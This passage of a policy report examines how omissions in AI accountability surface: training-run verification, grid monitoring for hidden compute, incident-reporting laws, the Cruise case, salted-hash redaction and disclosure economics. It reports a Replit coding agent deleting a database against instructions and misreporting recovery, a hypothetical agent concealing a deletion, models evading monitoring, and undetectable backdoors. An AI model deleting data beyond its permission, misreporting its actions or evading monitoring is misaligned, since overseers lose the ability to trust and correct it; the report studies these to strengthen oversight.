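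The memory test doesn't work for the opposite lie, in which the developer trains on extra data and leaves it out of the transcript, because the verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. Repeating the affected stretch of training does reveal the lie, because the declared data alone produces a different model. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues divided the run into 18 stretches and added undeclared data to one. Repeating that stretch exposed even an addition of computer code equal to only 5% of the amount of data declared.

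The verifier still has to choose the right stretch. An unusually large change between two saved copies is a clue, but a developer can avoid producing one by training on less of the declared data to make room for the undeclared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions to a few stretches, and that it can't yet find a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a few training examples can create. The method also requires the developer to reveal its data and model to the verifier, and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

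Later work has tried to catch smaller changes. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check during training that the developer is following the declared recipe, so that a backdoor can be detected before the run ends.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the model at every training step and repeats a random 1% of the steps. The system chooses which steps to repeat only after the developer has committed to their results, so the developer can't cheat only on steps that will go unchecked. The chance of catching undeclared data is about 95% if it affects 300 steps, but only 1% if it affects one. The verifier accepts one attempt per registered run and rejects any run that stops early, so a developer can't keep restarting until the checks miss every bad step. In the paper's main tests, with models of up to two billion parameters, the system made training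 at most 19% slower. The practical version assumes that the developer can't alter a scrambled program running on its own machine, which is doubtful if the developer is a well-funded company.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and made every step of a training run repeatable. Normally, two kinds of chip give slightly different results because they add long lists of numbers in different orders and round after each addition. The team fixed the order, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and expect the same result down to the last bit. Even a tiny amount of undeclared data would then show up in the step where the developer used it. Training took about five times as long as with standard software. Since no volunteer could repeat the whole run, many people have to check different steps, and a developer could still hide something in a step that nobody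 checks.

These methods establish how a developer made a model that it presented to a verifier, but they don't reveal a second model that the developer trained elsewhere and never mentioned.

### Sites missing from the declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats undeclared uses of known computing clusters and undeclared clusters as separate problems. Compute accounting covers only the first, because a developer could account for every chip-hour at three declared data centres while training a model at an undeclared fourth.

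Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. In 1992, North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The plutonium it presented was real, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. The inspectors needed evidence from outside the declaration, in this case the chemical traces left by the work, because weighing the declared plutonium more carefully would not have revealed the other separations.

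AI chips leave a trace in the electricity supply. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how well US grid data could reveal hidden clusters. A group of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest that could go unregistered under one draft treaty, draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, roughly the same as twenty homes. A developer could spread a training run over hundreds of such groups and link them over the internet.

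A group with its own electricity meter would be easy to spot because it runs day and night. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. Electricity companies have also found hidden loads of this size without the customer's help. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The electricity company compared the power it sent into each part of the network with the total on the customers' meters, investigated the differences, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

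That comparison doesn't help if the chips draw power through a factory's meter and the factory pays the bill. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. They need to find only one group of chips to expose the network, so random visits are more likely to discover a run spread over hundreds of sites than one at a few sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety agency OSHA makes each year.

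Putting all the chips in one place avoids that risk, but the site's power use could reveal it. Parshall calculates that a very large training run of 10^27 operations, completed within two years, would need about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty US industrial sites use enough power to hide a load of that size, so inspectors could visit them all. These estimates leave out off-grid power. A site with its own generators would not appear in any electricity company's records, so inspectors would have to find it another way, such as through satellite images or records of chip sales.

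## What incident-reporting rules require and how omissions surface

The law can oblige a company to disclose events that no outsider would otherwise find. It does this through four separate duties: to record events, to keep the records, to report serious incidents, and to answer a regulator's questions. A company can fulfil three of them and still leave something out under the fourth. Suppose all four applied to the refund agent's operator:

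| Duty | What the operator has to do | How the e-mail could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Run a system that logs events | The log covers database calls but not e-mail |
| Keep | Store the log for a set period | The operator deletes the log the day after the period ends |
| Report | Tell an authority about any incident that meets a legal definition | The operator concludes that the e-mail did no serious harm |
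| Answer | Give a regulator what it asks for | The regulator asks only for the database log |

Depending on the wording of the law, all four of these omissions could be legal.

### Five reporting rules

Two of the main reporting rules are articles of the EU AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. California's rule is in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's is in the RAISE Act, which the State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote before it took effect. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has a rule for crashes, most recently set out in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

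| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | NHTSA order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Crash with automated driving engaged |
| Who judges | The system's provider | The model's developer | The developer | The developer, but reasonable belief is enough | The company, but unverified allegations count |
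| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 if life is in danger | 5 days; monthly for minor crashes |
| Recipient | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | NHTSA |
| What becomes public | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | Anonymised yearly summary | Anonymised yearly summary | Most of each report |
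| Maximum penalty | Varies by country; €15 million or 3% of turnover if the AI Office is in charge | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

### The AI Act's logs and incidents

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but as Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A lender could log every credit decision but none of the tool calls behind those decisions, and argue that it had complied.

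Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

Article 73 requires the provider to report any *serious incident*. This means a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. The provider must not change the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the causes until it has informed the authorities. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider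 and the authorities immediately.

The July amendment postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general start date of August 2026 still stands. The duty to report is therefore formally in force, but the amendment also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

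Even then, many systems will be exempt. Under the European Union's amended text, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A company could sell a hiring system in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design, and have no duty under the Act to log or report anything about it.

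The amendment also gave the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole charge of certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. Their providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which then informs a national authority. The Act's main list of finable breaches leaves out Article 73, so the penalty for not reporting depends on national law. But the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them.

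Article 55 already applies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment didn't defer the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of systemic-risk models must track, document and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. It sets these deadlines for a first report:

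- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep the documentation for at least five years, ten times the minimum for a high-risk system's logs. Under the code, they should also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, which makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

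### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They define a *critical safety incident* in almost the same words, as any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.
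- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, neither act would require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also reduced its penalties, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

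New York's reporting deadline is harder to put off than California's. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the act's definitions don't cover, so a developer could argue that the period hadn't started because it was still investigating. New York's 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't formally concluded that one has.

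Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty sections of the New York State Senate's text and of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without risking either fine. California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the threshold.

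Both acts also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. These summaries may be more useful against omission than the incident reports. If a developer found in March that a model had been evading its monitoring, but described the monitoring as reliable in its April summary, an investigator who later obtained the internal records could compare them with that dated statement.

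Outsiders will see very little of what developers report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York has a similar exemption. The public gets a yearly summary without names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. As of December 2026, neither state has had to publish a count of incidents, so a lack of public reports can't show whether developers are complying.

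Members of the public can also report incidents, but the states don't have to review those reports. California's emergency office "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, and New York's rule is the same. If a developer leaves out an incident, the state can learn of it only through a report from the public.

A federal law could replace both acts. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's act as in tension with the Trump administration's push for federal legislation instead of a patchwork of state laws. According to IAPP, an executive order aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. But repealing a state law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and there had been neither when New York finished its amendments in March 2026. New York's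 office may accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, provided the developer sends New York a copy at the same time.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, so its rule has been tested far more than the others. It applies to the car makers, suppliers and operators that NHTSA names in the order. They have to report a crash if a driver-assistance or fully automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and the crash did any of the following:

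- killed someone
- sent someone to hospital
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- set off an air bag
- led to a vehicle being towed away (fully automated systems only)

Fully automated vehicles also have to report many less serious crashes each month, such as those with more than $1,000 of expected property damage.

These triggers leave little to a company's judgement. A company has "notice" once it receives information from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, and NHTSA counts alleged facts whether or not the company has verified them. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash, whereas a provider under Article 73 can spend days deciding whether its system was a likely cause.

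NHTSA also publishes most of each report. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the driving software version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative is the most important because it describes what happened in the crash.

The 2025 version of the order dropped two requirements that had helped to expose omissions, both listed in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). One required companies to file a report even in months when they had no crashes to report. A monthly "nothing to report" was a claim that a police report could later disprove, like the operator's signed total in the March case. Now a month without a report can mean either that the company had no crashes or that it hid one.

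The other requirement was that several companies report the same crash. If a car maker and the supplier of its driving software both had to file, each report was a check on the other. One report is now enough unless the companies have materially different information. NHTSA made these changes to reduce paperwork, which it now estimates at 19,208 hours a year across all the companies. Most duplicates presumably added nothing, but NHTSA doesn't discuss their value as a check.

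Some commenters wanted the order to cover more kinds of events. NHTSA declined, noting that reports of near misses would increase the burden. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### A deletion that hurts nobody

Suppose the refund agent misreads an instruction on a Friday night and deletes the records of 40,000 customers. The operator notices on Saturday and restores everything from a backup, and nobody is hurt. The model came from a large frontier developer, and the operator serves customers in Europe and the United States.

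| Rule | Does anyone have to report it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Almost certainly not | Handling refunds isn't a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | The harm was brief and reversible |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No death, injury or billion-dollar loss, and the model didn't deceive its developer |
| NHTSA order | No | No vehicle |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Perhaps | Losing personal data is a breach, even if the cause is an accident |

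The result may not change much if the agent also conceals what it did by telling the operator that the records are intact. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover deception "against the frontier developer", but the operator here is the developer's customer. The developer might never learn of the deception.

If a hospital used the agent and a patient was injured because doctors couldn't see the records, the state acts might apply, since they cover a loss of control that causes injury. But the model's developer would have to report the incident, and neither act requires the hospital, which would have the evidence, to tell the developer.

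The GDPR comes closest to covering the original incident, although it isn't an AI law. An organisation must report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The operator could reasonably decide that a one-day loss with a full recovery falls under this exception. However, Article 33 also requires it to document every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the regulator can check its decisions. The AI reporting rules would be much stronger if they also required companies to document the incidents they decide not to report.

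An operator could also leave an incident out of the register, but it would then be breaking a clear rule rather than making a debatable judgement about how serious the incident was.

### What Cruise left out

The best-documented omission from an AI incident report concerns Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

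The car's cameras recorded all of this, and Cruise kept the footage. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), then in force, required Cruise to report the crash. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the cars, gave its account in an order of 24 October 2023. The department met Cruise the day after the crash and watched a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The department found out only by talking to another government agency. It then asked for the full video, which arrived on 13 October. *Forbes* had already reported on 6 October, citing a local politician, that the car had dragged the woman.

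Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video at their meetings with regulators and rely on it to show the dragging, which they didn't describe aloud. Connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that employees had set out to mislead them. But connection problems can't explain why the written reports left out the dragging.

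| Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its permits for driverless cars in October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, with at least two years of additional reporting |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 |

In the criminal case, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge. The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company that was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Cruise had other problems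 too, so the omission can't account for all of this, but it did damage the company by losing it the trust of the regulators whose permission it needed.

The car's record was complete, so better logging would not have helped. The omission came to light because two agencies that had received different accounts spoke to each other, much as two readers of a log can discover a split view by comparing checkpoints. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to federal and other state agencies, so agencies can still compare accounts. Journalists and victims can't, because they don't see the reports.

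### Victims and bystanders

Few AI incidents leave public evidence like that of the Cruise crash. It happened on a city street, and firefighters had to free the woman from under the car. Anyone who knew where the first impact had been could tell that the car had moved.

A victim who knows what happened can supply the missing information. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the agent and had told it not to make changes. The agent also falsely told him that he couldn't recover the data. Lemkin described the incident on social media, and Replit's chief executive apologised. The case resembles the refund agent's deletion, and it became public because Lemkin was watching the agent work and had no reason to keep quiet.

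The refund agent's customers are in a worse position. They wouldn't notice a deletion that the operator reversed overnight.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal omissions that leave no trace outside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also forbids contracts that prevent such disclosures. This ban addresses a real problem, since in 2024 OpenAI had to release former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company. Large developers must also give the employees covered by SB 53 an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

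The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident may not qualify. A contractor would not qualify either, because lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of other laws, but someone who disclosed the refund agent's deletion might not be reporting a violation of any law.

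The final text of New York's RAISE Act contains no employee protections, although AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists them among its features. Employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law is broader than SB 53 in that it also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

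Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office had already opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

Legal protection doesn't ensure that anyone will speak up. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, yet the Department of Motor Vehicles heard about it from another agency. Many of those people may have assumed that the company had told the regulators, because employees who don't see the reports can't know what they leave out. Developers could reduce this problem by showing each incident report to the staff who handled the incident.

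### Inspections and requests

An inspector can look for incidents in the company's own files, even if no victim or informant has come forward. The July amendment gives the AI Office this power over the systems it supervises. During an inspection, its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. They may also order a company to retain data. If a company doesn't comply, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

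The AI Office can also ask for information in writing, through either a simple request or a formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the request includes a warning about fines for "incorrect or misleading" answers. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, and its warning also covers incomplete answers. The section on fines covers incomplete information "in reply to a request", without distinguishing between the two kinds of request, but a company might conclude from the different warnings that it can leave things out of a voluntary reply. If the AI Office suspects an omission, it should use a formal decision, which leaves no room for this argument.

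Timing may be a bigger problem, because the AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but companies have to keep high-risk systems' logs for only six months. Suppose a system causes a serious incident in January 2028 and the provider doesn't report it. By August, the provider can delete the logs on its normal schedule. If an employee comes forward in 2029, the AI Office can still fine the provider, but an order to retain data can't bring back the logs. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence it knew it would need, but routine deletion before anyone has complained is much harder to punish.

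### Journalists and incident databases

Journalists can publish information that a regulator keeps confidential. Under NHTSA's order, a news story about a crash also gives the company notice of it, so a company that had overlooked the crash must then report it. NHTSA uses media reports and drivers' complaints to decide what to investigate.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of such reports that volunteers and researchers have built since 2020. Anyone can submit an incident, and most entries are based on news coverage, so the database is a second record that AI companies don't write. But it mostly contains what journalists found interesting and could find out. A chatbot that gives a celebrity's name to a stranger is more likely to appear there than an agent that deletes a supplier's invoices, and incidents inside a developer's own offices rarely appear.

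Comparing the database with a company's reports can still prove that the company left out a particular incident listed in the database. But outsiders can read only the crash reports, not those filed under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act.

### How much goes unreported

No one appears to have measured what share of AI incidents goes unreported. Researchers in other safety fields have measured underreporting by comparing reports with a more complete list from another source.

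| Field | Share not reported | What the researchers compared reports with |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of medicines | Median of 94% across 37 studies | Mostly cases found through closer monitoring of patients |
| Harm to hospital patients in the US | 86% | Doctors' review of medical records |
| US road crashes with injuries | About 32% | A telephone survey of drivers |
| US road crashes with only property damage | About 60% | The same survey |

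*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the first figure. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, gives the second. The road figures cover crashes that nobody reported to the police, and NHTSA uses them to estimate the costs of crashes.

The hospital study also examined why staff hadn't reported the harm. Staff hadn't thought of about three in five of all the harmful events as something to report. About a quarter were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't this time. Most of the gap came from how people understood the rule, and very little of it need have involved deliberate hiding. This is a reason to prefer triggers based on visible facts, such as NHTSA's use of an air bag going off, to phrases like "serious harm" that staff have to interpret.

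These rates don't carry over to AI. Doctors who report side effects often do so voluntarily and gain nothing by hiding them, whereas an AI developer may be fined for not reporting an incident and get bad publicity for reporting it. The accuracy of the rates also depends on how complete the fuller list is. If a nurse never wrote down a patient's fall, the doctors reviewing the records would have missed it too, so the true share of unreported harm may be above 86%.

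An average rate also doesn't help to judge a particular company. If one developer reports 20 incidents and another reports five, the first may have more accidents or may be more honest. If it is more honest, multiplying both numbers by the same factor would penalise it for that.

Researchers could estimate a rate for AI without a complete list, using a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose a regulator has reports of 40 incidents in a year, journalists have found 30, and ten incidents are on both lists. The regulator's list then contains a third of the incidents that journalists found. If it contains a third of all incidents, there were 120:

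`total ≈ (40 × 30) / 10 = 120`

The companies would have failed to report 80 of them, or two-thirds, and 60 would be on neither list.

This assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful. Dramatic incidents are likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 20 incidents in common instead of ten, the estimate would fall to 60. If companies mostly report what journalists are unlikely to discover, the estimate will be too high.

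The researchers also need to know which incidents appear on both lists. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, so anyone can try to match them with police records or news stories. California and New York will publish only anonymous totals, which can't be matched to individual incidents. But state officials hold the full reports and could compare them with the incident databases, then publish the estimated rate without naming any company.

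## What a refusal to disclose allows others to conclude

State officials can compare incident reports because they hold them. Most people who want a record have to ask the company, which may refuse, send a redacted version, or reply that it has nothing to send. What they can conclude depends mostly on whether the record exists and what other reasons the company might have for withholding it.

### Refusals that leave a trace

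Suppose a customer asks the refund agent's operator for every log entry about their account. If the operator sends the log with one entry blacked out, the customer knows that the entry exists and roughly when the harness wrote it, and can ask a regulator or a court to look at it. If the operator sends a summary that skips the entry, the customer doesn't know there is an entry to ask about.

A blacked-out passage shows that the operator removed something, but the operator could still rewrite the hidden text before a judge sees it. Including a hash of the removed text in the record makes any rewriting detectable. If a court later orders disclosure, anyone can hash the text that the operator produces and check whether it matches the hash in the record.

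An operator can redact part of an entry in this way only if the harness hashed the entry's fields separately when it wrote them. The entry is then a small Merkle tree, with leaves for the time, tool, recipient, attachment and approval. The operator hands over the fields it is willing to show and only the hashes of the others. The customer computes the entry's hash from these and checks it with an ordinary inclusion proof.

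### Why short text needs a salt

A plain hash hides a long document well, but a reader can often work out a short field by hashing every possible value and seeing which one matches. If the approval field can only contain "yes" or "no", that takes two hashes. A customer's name is hardly safer, since a laptop can hash 40,000 names in well under a second. In 2014, New York City released the records of about 173 million taxi trips with the licence numbers hashed. There were so few possible numbers that a software engineer hashed all of them within minutes and recovered the originals.

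The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the harness joins to the text before hashing it. In the toy rule, let 1 stand for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let the hash be the last three digits of 37 × salt + 11 × answer. If the hash in the log is 845, the salt could be 482 with the answer "yes" or 185 with the answer "no", so a reader who doesn't know the salt learns nothing about the answer.

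Under the toy rule, an operator that had committed to "yes" could later reveal the salt 185 and claim that the answer was "no". SHA-256 rules this out in practice.

Each field needs its own salt. If all the fields shared one, revealing it to open the first field would let readers guess the rest. The operator also has to keep the salts, because without them it can't prove what a redacted field contained. An operator that regrets a record could therefore deliberately discard the salts.

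### Erasing data from a log that only grows

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have an organisation erase their data. If a log contains names and messages, its operator can't erase them without breaking the log's hashes. The usual solution is to keep the text in an ordinary database and put only its salted hash in the log. When a customer asks for erasure, the operator deletes the text and the salt. The log still verifies, but nobody can test a guess against the remaining hash.

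Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder allows a variant of this because it encrypts each event under its own key. Destroying the key makes the event unreadable, unless a backup holds another copy.

It is less certain that this legally counts as erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepted that deleting the secret behind such a hash comes close to erasure, but did not treat the two as equivalent. The remaining fields also matter, because an account number beside the hash could still identify the customer.

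The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. An operator of a high-risk AI system could refuse to erase a log while the AI Act requires the operator to store it. Once the required storage period ends, the operator would need another reason to refuse.

A dishonest operator could also misuse erasure by destroying the text of an embarrassing e-mail and claiming that a customer had requested it. A sensible design would record each erasure in a new log entry containing the date, the legal ground, the position of the erased entry and a salted hash of the request. If the log showed twelve erasures but the operator could produce only ten requests, an auditor could identify the two erasures to question.

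### Reasons to keep something back

The refund agent's log contains other customers' files, so its operator has a duty to withhold much of it. Developers have further reasons to withhold information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

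California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact the documents that the act requires it to publish if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for it permits, and must keep the full text for five years.

Under these provisions, most redactions leave a trace. But the act doesn't require a hash of the removed text, so an investigator who asks for that text in the fourth year has to trust that the developer hasn't changed it. Publishing a salted hash beside each redaction would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets.

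A developer can also show the material to an outsider who agrees to keep it confidential. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. The public then has to rely on METR's judgement and on the terms that govern what METR may publish.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR's reviews show how much a redaction can change a reader's view. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR received an internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, examples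 Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A member of the public could therefore have read all of the public version and come away with too high an opinion of the monitoring, even if every word was true. The public version did acknowledge that the monitoring didn't cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it, but only the internal version described those ways. Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data.

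Security is a good reason to redact a record, but it doesn't tell readers much about the contents. The worse a security weakness is, the stronger the case for hiding it and the more embarrassing it would be to publish. An outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell whether it was made for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Under the terms of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could redact it or veto its publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic made no redactions, that its feedback led only to minor changes, and that their conclusions stayed the same. This is reassuring about the published review, but if a developer vetoed a different review and the evaluator wasn't free to mention it, the public would have no trace of either the review or the veto.

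METR had better terms for its next project, which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions about risk anyway, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

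An evaluator can also vouch that nothing important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no company redacted anything that mattered to the conclusions. METR's reputation would suffer if a leaked document later contradicted that statement, so the statement is stronger evidence than silence.

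Readers can disagree about what hidden evidence supports, even when it is carefully described. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted METR as implying that the case for rapid acceleration was stronger than the one it was allowed to make. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

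### The unravelling argument

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal even unflattering information, because a buyer who knows that a seller has the information will assume the worst about whatever the seller withholds.

Suppose four developers have each tested their model, and the safety scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80. Buyers know these four scores but not which developer has which, and they pay according to the score they expect.

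| Developers still silent | Average score that buyers expect from them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 60 and 80 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

In a simple example, four developers have scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Buyers know the four scores but not which developer has which, so they assume that any developer that doesn't publish has the average of the unpublished scores. If nobody published, that average would be 50, so the developers with 60 and 80 publish. The average of the remaining two is 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers now know that its score is 20.

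The argument needs five premises:

1. Each developer has a score, and buyers know this.
2. Buyers can verify a published score, so a developer can stay silent but can't lie.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. Every developer wants buyers to believe that its score is as high as possible.
5. Buyers notice silence and interpret it sceptically.

Tamper-evident logs help with the second premise, though they can't rule out that the developer recorded a false score. The third premise fails whenever publishing would reveal a secret. If that loss is equivalent to 15 points, the developer with 40 would be left with 25 after publishing, less than the 30 it gets by staying silent alongside the developer with 20. The unravelling can then stop with both developers silent, even though one is twice as safe as the other.

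The fourth premise holds for a safety score but not for every kind of evidence. A test showing that a model can do most of a researcher's job might impress investors and alarm regulators. If a developer withholds the result of this kind of test, readers can't easily tell whether it was high or low.

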